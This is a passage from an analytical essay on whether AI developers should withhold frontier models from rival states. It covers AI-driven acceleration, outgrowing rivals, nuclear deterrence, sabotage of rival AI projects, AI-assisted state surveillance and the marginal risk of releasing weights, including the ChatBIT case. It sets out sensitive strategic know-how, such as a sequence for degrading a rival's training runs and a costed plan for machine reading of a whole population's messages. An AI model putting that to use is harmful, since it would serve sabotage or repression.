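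They then compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that it made them 4 times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9 percent per point. At that rate, the loop would have about three fifths of the strength it needs, and probably less, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain.

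The 9 percent is an average over a period in which the effect was probably increasing, and it relies on engineers' beliefs about their own work. Two of the co-authors, writing for METR (2026) in July, called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their work is evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but only weak evidence about the next few years.

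A shortage of chips could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If better models cannot replace experiments, a state with excellent models and few chips will soon have more ideas than it can test. The acceleration might also be mostly limited to software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, with much slower progress elsewhere. A state might then gain a huge lead in hacking but a much smaller one in building missiles.

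Even a strong feedback loop would not by itself make a lead permanent, because the follower has its own loop and reaches the same acceleration some months later. The capability gap grows, perhaps enormously, while progress is speeding up, but the follower catches up as both states approach the limits of physics and computing. The leader would stay superior only if it did something irreversible before then.

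### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also make its lead permanent through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative, starts by observing that two economies growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is 8 times the size of the British one, for example, it remains 8 times as large.

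Once AI and robots can do all work, a country could turn output directly into more labour, which would produce more output. A larger economy might then grow at a faster rate than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the economy's initial size and *k* sets the speed of growth. If one economy starts twice as large as another, it will have doubled by the time the smaller one has grown by a third, making it three times as large as the smaller one. When the smaller economy has grown by two thirds, the larger is five times its original size and six times as large as the smaller one. Soon afterwards the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can describe only a phase of growth. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

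Countries that trade freely with one another grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded with one another. A country or alliance would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks an American lead in AI might raise the country's share to about 70 percent, and notes that the United States and its allies together already exceed half. Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs, but a government that expected its economy to double every year might accept a few months of losses.

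Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can steal or reverse-engineer technologies that the leader had to discover, or train their own models on the leader's outputs. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and the new machines would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

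A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter argued that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the others if they neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. This argument is reasonable for research methods, but it doesn't apply to machines that the leader sells abroad. It also avoids much of the difficulty by assuming that other countries wouldn't attack.

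The leader's growth eventually reaches the limits of technology, and its rivals then catch up. Forethought argues that the leader could claim the energy and materials of the solar system while it was still ahead, turning a temporary lead in technology into a lasting lead in resources. That lead would be permanent in the strict sense, but no model that a company might publish today is close to making it possible.

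### Nuclear weapons

A state that had outgrown its rivals would still have to deal with their nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on the second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that a state with much better AI could not dominate its nuclear-armed rivals as long as those rivals kept their second strike. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, they pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

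A state could escape this limit only by destroying nearly all of a rival's weapons at once, blocking the order to retaliate, or shooting down the remaining missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the sea is full of noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, from magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and from satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could extend the search, but the attacker would need an enormous number of them, many in waters the defender controls. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Missing one submarine might mean losing dozens of cities, since each can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

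Mobile launchers, the trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles, look more vulnerable. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding a known type of vehicle in a mass of images. An attacker would need only approximate positions, because it could bombard a small area with nuclear warheads. The defender can respond cheaply with netting, decoys and faster trucks, and in a crisis it could attack the attacker's satellites.

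The systems that carry orders are perhaps the most exposed to AI, because an attacker could try to hack into them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this the most uncertain part of their analysis. The American system alone has more than 150 components, including bunkers and airborne command posts, and an attacker cannot rehearse on the real network without appearing to start a nuclear war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister to open if the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch a response automatically.

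Missile defence has to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads, all within about half an hour. Better software would help with tracking and with identifying decoys, but the defender would still have to build interceptors, which cost much more than decoys. A state could also bypass missile defence, for example by sending a weapon into a port on an underwater drone.

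Lieber and Press are less confident that arsenals will survive. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that technology was eroding deterrence well before current AI models existed. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of the same research, they estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 silos would have survived in 1985, compared with about 20 in 2017. With two warheads per silo and independent chances, about 2 would survive on average in 2017. The chance of destroying all 200 would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or roughly 13 percent, so an attacker who needed complete success would probably fail.

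Academic theorists and American policymakers tend to disagree about how completely a first strike must succeed. Most theorists think a state gains little by destroying 90 percent of a rival's arsenal if the remaining weapons can still ruin the attacker. American policy has long treated losing two cities as much better than losing twenty. If the American view is right, AI could change what a state dares to do long before it makes a perfect first strike possible.

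In *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines had become vulnerable. Lieber and Press themselves expect the most powerful countries to be able to keep their arsenals safe, while weaker ones struggle. If so, the United States might one day threaten China's arsenal, but China would have much more difficulty overcoming America's, even with a lead in AI. That weakens the fear of permanent Chinese superiority.

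The reassuring analysis depends on defenders having time to adapt. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, doubts that they will. In the version republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, he suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth. The leading country could then deploy the necessary sensors and weapons quickly, while countries with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast advance would create periods of danger. But they think that governments would still need time to test new systems and reorganise, and that few leaders would launch hundreds of nuclear weapons in reliance on an untried method.

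Deterrence also leaves room for a great deal of coercion. A state might win a war over a neighbour's territory, or cripple a rival's trade, without threatening the other country's survival. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if advanced AI leaves deterrence intact, and that if it undermines deterrence, the danger is grave whoever wins.

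### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states might try to sabotage a rival's AI programme long before that rival could threaten their nuclear arsenals. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. The paper distinguishes superiority that leaves nuclear deterrence in place from a "strategic monopoly", which would put every rival at one state's mercy. It argues that no major power would wait for another to achieve such a monopoly, and calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

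A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with training data or weights, or have hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues consider defence impractical. A data centre above ground cannot withstand modern missiles, and one deep underground might take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

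If they are right, states would stop any attempt at permanent superiority, and the military case for withholding models would be much weaker. But there is good reason to doubt this, because a state can only sabotage a dangerous project if it knows the project exists. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it. Winter-Levy similarly argues that other countries might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing the intelligence data it already collects.

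It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for something everyone can see has happened. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike a nuclear-armed state first, based on a forecast of what a training run might produce. Companies routinely train more capable models for commercial reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers.

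Sabotage might even help make a lead permanent. The state with the best models would probably be better at breaking into other countries' data centres and at protecting its own. It could repeatedly slow its rivals without bombing anyone, which is roughly what Francis has in mind. MAIM is stable only if the follower can still hurt the leader, and a large enough lead in cyber operations could remove that ability.

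### How earlier leads ended

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, which is probably the closest any modern state has come to a decisive advantage. It did not use them to prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. During those years the Soviet Union consolidated its control of Eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin. Its first bomb copied an American plutonium design obtained by its spies. Winter-Levy attributes American restraint to leaders who did not want another war, did not want to be the aggressor, and did not believe the public would tolerate a surprise attack. The United States also had very few bombs at first, so defeating the Soviet Union with them would have been less certain than its monopoly suggests.

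The precedent shows that a leader may let a decisive advantage lapse. It is weaker evidence of what an authoritarian government would do, since some of the restraint came from public opinion. Also, unlike a bomb, a capable model could help its owner design the next one.

Other innovations have spread more slowly and unevenly. Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the pace depends on an innovation's cost and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. The British navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to work out how to fight with it, and very few countries have matched them since. The carrier fits Mitre's point that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. But if reorganising is hard, a state that manages it could stay ahead for a long time.

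Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) gives stronger support to the idea of long leads, arguing that weapons have become harder to copy as they have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build ships comparable to Britain's revolutionary battleship, the Dreadnought. China struggled for much longer to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage, because stolen plans do not include the engineering and manufacturing experience needed to make them work.

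An AI model is easier to copy than a fighter jet, since a copied weights file runs just as well as the original, but the weapons it helps design still have to be built. A state could therefore have a short lead in models and a much longer one in the equipment they help design. A very capable model might also shorten the equipment lead by giving imitators some of the experience they lack. Gilli and Gilli describe advantages that last for decades but are not permanent. A supporter of withholding the most capable models could fairly answer that a lead of twenty years is dangerous enough, because a country can lose a war in far less time.

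## Deep repression by the state

Repression, unlike conquest, does not require better AI than other countries have, because the government's opponents are its own citizens. The danger depends on whether AI lets a government do what earlier police states could not, and on how capable the model must be to do it.

### What held earlier police states back

Mass surveillance used to take a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a population of roughly 16.4 million, or one for every 180 citizens. China would need nearly 8 million to match that ratio. Including the Stasi's informants, of whom there were about 180,000, the ratio was about one in 60. Even so, the Stasi could not listen to every call, and much of what it learned went into paper files that were slow to search. Software can now transcribe, translate, read and search, so a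 government can watch far more people without hiring proportionally more staff.

A police state also needs people to carry out its orders. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces waiting there did not shoot. Soldiers may hold back because they sympathise with a crowd, or because they fear ending up on the losing side. Fully autonomous weapons would weaken this check on the state. People would still have to build, repair and command the machines, but they could be a small group that the ruler pays well and watches closely. No government is publicly known to have such a force for use against its own citizens.

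Existing software takes the milder step of exposing officials who use their discretion. *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a case-handling system for prosecutors in Shanghai. If its model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must explain the choice and send an approval form to a superior. Prosecutors can still be lenient, but their superiors will know. In Xinjiang, early versions of a policing platform wrongly marked some people as high risk, and officers had orders to follow the platform without question.

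Rulers have a harder time finding out what people think. Frightened citizens praise the government in public and officials pass good news upwards, so the ruler cannot tell loyalty from fear. This is one reason revolutions have so often surprised the governments they overthrew. A model that reads private messages and tracks purchases and movements might estimate people's opinions from what they do when they are not performing for the authorities. Chinese companies already sell simpler versions of such tools. Eefung, a firm in Changsha, markets a system that monitors discussion on social networks around the clock and gives clients early warning of trouble.

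### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Suppose that a government wants a language model to read every message its 1.4 billion citizens send. If each person sends 50 messages a day and each message is 30 tokens long, the model has to read

1.4 billion × 50 × 30 = 2.1 trillion tokens a day.

At an illustrative price of 10 US cents per million tokens, this costs about 210,000 dollars a day, or 77 million dollars a year. Even at ten times that price, it would cost only about 55 cents per citizen per year.

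The government could also run the model on its own chips. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token it reads, so reading the whole day's messages would take about 3.4 × 10²² operations, or 3.9 × 10¹⁷ per second. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ per second on such work, so about 1,000 of them would be enough on average. Busy hours and the instructions that accompany each batch of messages might require several times as many, but that would still be a tiny fraction of the number in the clusters that train frontier models.

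Mistakes are a bigger problem than cost. The citizens in this example send 70 billion messages a day, and a model that flagged one innocent message in 1,000 would raise 70 million false alarms daily. If each reviewer could check 500 alarms a day, the government would need 140,000 reviewers, more than the Stasi's entire full-time staff. It could instead pass each flagged message, with 1,000 tokens of the surrounding conversation, to a much better model. At 10 dollars per million tokens, again an illustrative price, this second reading would cost 700,000 dollars a day. The better model would read about a thirtieth as much text as the cheap one but cost more than three times as much.

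Chinese censorship gives some idea of where cheap models fall short. According to Ryan and colleagues, AI now does much of the censoring, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds. But in about 100 job advertisements from 2025, they found companies still hiring people to judge satire, coded speech and shifts in what the party tolerates. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about 420 to 840 dollars. These reviewers also correct the software's mistakes, which helps engineers improve it. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the need for reviewers, but at such wages companies have little reason to pay much for a frontier model.

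A police state can also tolerate errors that a fair court could not, since wrongful suspicion frightens people too. Withholding only frontier models would therefore probably not stop such a state from reading its citizens' messages en masse, though it might make the reading less accurate.

The government also needs access to the messages. This is easy in China, where Tencent, the owner of WeChat, has extended its monitoring from public posts to private chats. A government whose citizens use encrypted foreign apps would have to ban the apps or break into the phones. A more capable model could help a good deal with breaking into well-protected phones.

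### What police forces have requested, commissioned and used

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts that the company banned because their users appeared to have links to Chinese government entities. One user asked the company's model for help with project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by people whom the police class as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

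Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body has used either tool. Two other users tried to find out who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT gave them only public information. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of individuals rather than large-scale adoption by an institution. The requests show what some people close to the Chinese state want, but they are weak evidence that a frontier model helped much, because many models can draft proposals and sales material.

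OpenAI found stronger evidence of a working operation when it banned a user with links to Chinese law enforcement. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) recounts that the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the police had gone ahead with the campaign without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a wider effort to silence critics in China and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models, especially Chinese ones, that the police ran on their own machines. The methods included filing abusive complaints to get dissidents' accounts closed, forging documents, and impersonating American officials.

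OpenAI found online activity that matched some of these methods, but much of the account is based on what one user wrote. The company also has a commercial reason to show that hosted access lets it catch abusers. Still, the episode suggests that a refusal by a leading American model did little to stop the police, and that they needed a large staff even with AI.

Other systems are publicly funded. In 2023 the Chinese Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its researchers want to build a platform that tracks topics and sentiment in these languages, gives early warning, and supports decisions about how to respond. Ryan and colleagues explain that DeepSeek and most other commercial models are not good enough at these languages for this. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans,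 too few to interest companies, so the state pays for the work. A foreign developer that published a model with excellent Uyghur would save the police some of this work, so this is one of the more plausible ways publication could deepen repression.

Police, prosecutors and prisons also report that they already use AI systems. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", a platform that combines data from cameras, sensors and city services. In March 2025 Fujian's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments into profiles to guide their "management and control". By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, had adopted Spark, a language model from the Chinese company iFlyTek.

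Ryan and colleagues did not examine each claim in detail, and they warn that officials and vendors have reason to exaggerate, so some of these capabilities may be mostly marketing. They judge that the use of generative AI in city surveillance is at an early stage, and that AI has so far changed the degree of the threat from the Chinese justice system more than its nature. The evidence on the older camera network is clearer. During the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police tracked down and visited even protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer.

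### Evidence that surveillance reduces protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measured what happened before and after police in China bought facial recognition, rather than relying on officials' claims. The study took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them to government contracts with facial-recognition companies, by prefecture (an administrative area below the province) and quarter. After unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

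It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy more where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which the police do not control. Some conditions make protest more likely, especially on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in China. The economists tested whether the same weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in places with more facial recognition.

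It did. In the main estimate, one standard deviation more of protest-friendly weather raises unrest by

0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

standard deviations, where *A* is the police's accumulated stock of facial-recognition contracts, in standard deviations above the average. A prefecture with average purchases has an effect of 0.92, and one with *A* = 1 has an effect of 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without facial recognition did not have this effect, and neither did AI that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had bought.

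Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This fits the idea that AI reduces the labour needed for surveillance.

The study relies on random variation in the weather, but the technology was not assigned at random, so prefectures that bought more of it may have differed in ways the checks missed. The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, though it reaches the 5 percent level after accounting for differences in population. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. The estimated one-quarter reduction in weather-driven incidents also falls far short of making organised opposition nearly impossible.

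Even so, this study is probably the best evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government control its population. The contracts date from 2013 to 2019, and none of the technology was a large language model. The study therefore supports the claim that AI can aid repression, but it gives no reason to think that this requires frontier models.

### How long such rule could last

Dictatorships have fallen to invasion, coups, revolts and economic failure, and many have softened after a ruler's death. The economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat* considers which of these changes technology might prevent. Caplan thought totalitarian rule was particularly vulnerable at succession, since the successors of both Stalin and Mao relaxed it. Comparison with freer and richer countries also undermined belief in the system. Better surveillance, longer lives for rulers and ways of selecting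 or producing obedient people could make such rule more stable, and a world government would leave no foreign countries for comparison. Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5 percent chance of emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He had no data to calculate this figure, so it is little more than an expression of his belief that the risk deserves attention.

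In their 2022 paper *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described in more detail how AI might do this. A regime could store many digital copies of a detailed description of its goals and compare them to correct any errors. AI systems as capable as people would interpret the goals and run the institutions that pursue them. If one system began to drift, others could detect the change and restore it from a stored copy. The systems would not age, so the regime would not face a succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

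The mechanism requires AI that can replace the officials, a reliable way to make it keep the goals it starts with, and enough power to defeat any outside threat. Today's models meet none of these conditions. A single repressive country among strong neighbours would be less secure, although nuclear weapons already protect some governments against invasion. A dictatorship that lasted fifty years longer because of AI would also be terrible, and would require much less than a permanent lock-in.

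In a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* article, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace doubted that AI will serve dictators so well. They argued that a model in an authoritarian state learns from data distorted by censorship and fear. When the ruler acts on the model's predictions, people adjust what they say and do, and their behaviour becomes new data that seem to confirm the predictions. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but journalists, courts and voters can expose the errors.

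Chinese rules show how such distortion could enter a model. Under a 2025 national standard, providers of generative AI must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable". They must also check at least 4,000 items from each collection by hand, and at least 96 percent must comply. A model trained only on data that passes these checks may poorly represent what critics of the government believe.

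However, the security services could train their own model on uncensored text instead of using the public's. They could also give it private messages and location records, which people find harder to falsify than survey answers. Officials would still have reasons to soften bad news before it reached the country's leaders.

A misinformed dictatorship can also last. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated harvests, the state took grain as if there were a surplus, and tens of millions of people starved, but the Communist Party remained in power. The argument about distorted data is thus a better reason to expect AI-assisted dictatorships to govern badly than to expect them to fall. For the same reason, they might also blunder into conflicts with other countries.

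### From repression abroad to a decision about release

Even if AI makes repression much deeper, it does not follow that a developer in another country should withhold a model. A government can be authoritarian toward its own people without being aggressive toward other countries. Some governments are brutal at home and cautious abroad, and democracies have started wars.

Supporters of withholding often assume without argument that a state that represses its own people also threatens other countries. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), Amodei points to China's AI capability, its autocratic government and its surveillance state. These are good reasons to fear for people in China, who Amodei writes in his essay are the most likely victims, but they are much weaker evidence of a threat to Americans. Treating them as proof of hostile plans could increase the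 danger, because each side can mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

The objection is stronger against an argument from national security than against a moral one. A developer may refuse to contribute to severe abuse wherever the victims live, just as a company can refuse to sell equipment to a torturer even if it doesn't expect the torturer to attack its own country. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), an ASPI commentary that accompanied the report, criticises Silicon Valley's usual idea of AI safety for omitting protection from governments. A developer that accepted this criticism would have to apply the same standard to surveillance by democracies.

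A seller can turn away one police force and supply everyone else, but a developer that publishes weights cannot choose who downloads them. It can keep them from the Chinese police only by withholding them from everyone, including journalists and dissidents who might want a model that no company can monitor. The moral reason for refusing is also weaker if the police already have something just as useful. A company may still be right to refuse to take part in abuse when its refusal changes nothing, but a government that wants to reduce repression needs a measure that changes what the police can do.

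Exports extend repression beyond a country's borders. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. The Minzu University laboratory also collects online material from countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Beraja and colleagues found that companies that received a first police contract after local unrest became about three times as likely to begin exporting. Over the following two years, each also produced about ten more software products, an increase of roughly 49 percent, including commercial ones. Repression at home can therefore help pay for tools that other governments buy.

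Governments that buy exported surveillance tools usually want to watch their own citizens, so exporting these tools is still not an attack on another country. But it widens the moral argument, because the possible victims live in many countries. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei likewise wrote that his concern was not solely the Chinese Communist Party. A small dictatorship without an AI industry depends on models that others build, so one developer's decision to limit release might matter more there than in China. It would matter little, though, if a Chinese company were willing to supply a complete system with a good enough model.

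## What publishing a model gives a rival state

A published model adds to a state's power only if it lets the state do something it could not do before.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this addition marginal risk, which they define as the extent to which open models increase intentional misuse beyond what closed models, or older technologies such as web search, already allow. They surveyed research on scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and similar misuse, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps they recommend for assessing it. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, examines existing defences, shows what the release adds, assesses how hard the added risk would be to defend against,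 and states the assumptions.

For a rival state, estimating the risk without the release takes the most work, because a state has more alternatives than a scammer. It may be able to use:

- models from its own companies and laboratories
- open models that somebody has already published
- a model distilled from the outputs of a hosted one
- stolen weights

A release adds only the capabilities that the state could not get from the best of these substitutes. The best substitute depends on the purpose. DeepSeek's models are strong at programming but poor at Uyghur, so a foreign model that was good at both might help the police in Xinjiang a good deal without helping Chinese programmers at all.

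### How long the gain lasts

A rival state's gain from a released model is how much better the model does a task than the best substitute the state has at the time. If the substitute is already as good when the model is released, the state gains nothing. If the substitute is worse but improving, the gain shrinks over time, and the state has a head start until the substitute catches up.

Suppose the released model is 8 months ahead of the state's best model, and the state's own models improve at a steady pace. On the day of release, the state is 8 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That gain shrinks to 5 months after three months and to nothing after eight. A model only 4 months ahead would give half the initial gain for half as long, or a quarter of the total. If capability rises by *g* a month and the lead is *L* months, the gain summed over time is ½*gL*². A developer therefore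 has much more reason to hesitate if its model is far ahead of the rival's than if it is slightly ahead.

This calculation can understate the gain. Some of what a state does during the head start has effects that outlast it, such as breaking into a network and leaving a hidden way back in, or finishing a weapon design. A laboratory could also use the released model to write code and training data for its own next model, and so finish that model sooner.

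The argument that a rival's gain is temporary is weaker when a company publishes repeatedly. If an American company published every new model on the day it was finished, the rival's head start from each would run out after some months, but the next release would renew it. The rival would always have a model as good as the company's best. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that judging each release only against what already exists can hide a large total increase in risk, because each small addition becomes part of the baseline for the next. It recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate. A developer setting a standing policy should therefore compare a world with regular releases to one without them, not only the latest release to the one before.

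### Weights, methods and hosted access

Weights help a state that is short of chips more than anything else a developer could publish, because the developer has already done the training. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 16 times as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If it is roughly right, obtaining GPT-5's weights would have spared China a computation far larger than the one used to train one of its own best models.

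The state still needs chips to run the model, but a single copy doesn't take many. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, so eight of them could hold the weights with a little room for the text the model is working on. A state that wanted to run a million copies for weapons research would need vastly more hardware, which it would not get by downloading the model.

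Published weights also let an army keep its data private. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people who run a model on their own machines don't have to send their data to the developer. An army could use the model on secret documents, even on a network with no outside connection.

A laboratory can also learn from the weights. It can examine what happens inside the model and query it without limit, with no provider to close its accounts. It can record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is more useful for training a new model than the finished text alone. But the weights file does not contain the training data or the exercises on which the developer trained the model. These matter more than they used to. After a model has learned from a large body of text, it practises tasks and receives feedback in a stage called post-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never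 Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this stage took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026. A laboratory that has only the finished model cannot easily repeat this work to build something better.

If the developer publishes its training methods instead, the laboratory gets no model and has to supply all the compute itself, but it can use what it learns on every later model. Suppose the leader has 16 times as much compute as the rival, and its methods get three times as much out of each chip, for an effective advantage of 16 × 3 = 48. If it publishes the methods, the advantage falls to 16. The compute figure is realistic, since 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but the threefold advantage in methods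 is only an illustration. Published methods have already spread this way. The Beijing company 01.AI built its 2023 Yi models on the published architecture of Meta's Llama, an American open model, and trained the weights itself.

With hosted access, the provider supplies the chips, so a user needs almost none. That could be valuable to a country with few chips, but an army would be reckless to send war plans to an American company's servers, and the company could close its account when a war began. A laboratory can keep the model's outputs, however, and use them to distil a model of its own. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way. A laboratory that can already distil a hosted model gains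 less from the weights than one with no access, so publishing adds most when the company has shown the model to nobody.

### ChatBIT, the military tool built on Llama

In November 2024, Reuters reported the best-known case of an army using an American open model. Six Chinese researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama with 13 billion weights. They came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer questions, process intelligence and support operational decisions. In a June 2024 paper, they claimed that it outperformed some other models roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4. According to Reuters, they did not say how they had measured this or whether anyone had put the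 tool into service.

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American institute that studies the Chinese military, told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. Representative McCaul, who had sponsored the ENFORCE Act earlier that year, was also alarmed. Meta answered that its terms forbid military use, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own. In practice, Meta could not enforce these terms against someone who already had the weights.

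Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, replied that the use was pedestrian. He seems to be right about ChatBIT itself. Thousands of companies have fine-tuned a small model to answer questions about their field, and 100,000 dialogues are a tiny amount of text compared with the trillion or more tokens on which Meta trained Llama. In September 2023, nine months before the ChatBIT paper appeared, the Chinese company Baichuan published a model of the same size that beat Llama on exam questions in both Chinese and English, according to Baichuan's own tests. If Meta had never released Llama, the researchers could have built much the same tool on Baichuan's model.

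Cheung's evidence better supports a claim about intentions. PLA researchers used an American model when it was convenient, so they would presumably use a much better one if somebody published it. Reuters also found some work that was less ordinary than ChatBIT. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned maker of military aircraft, described using Llama 2 to develop strategies for jamming an enemy's electronics from the air. But describing a use does not show that it worked, or that a Chinese model would have done it worse.

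The ChatBIT paper was published about a year after Meta released the model ChatBIT was built on, which also suggests that armies may be slow to use what they download. A head start of six or eight months would have been over by then. A cyber unit could probably move much faster, because it can use a new model without asking the rest of the army to change anything.

### DeepSeek in Chinese military procurement

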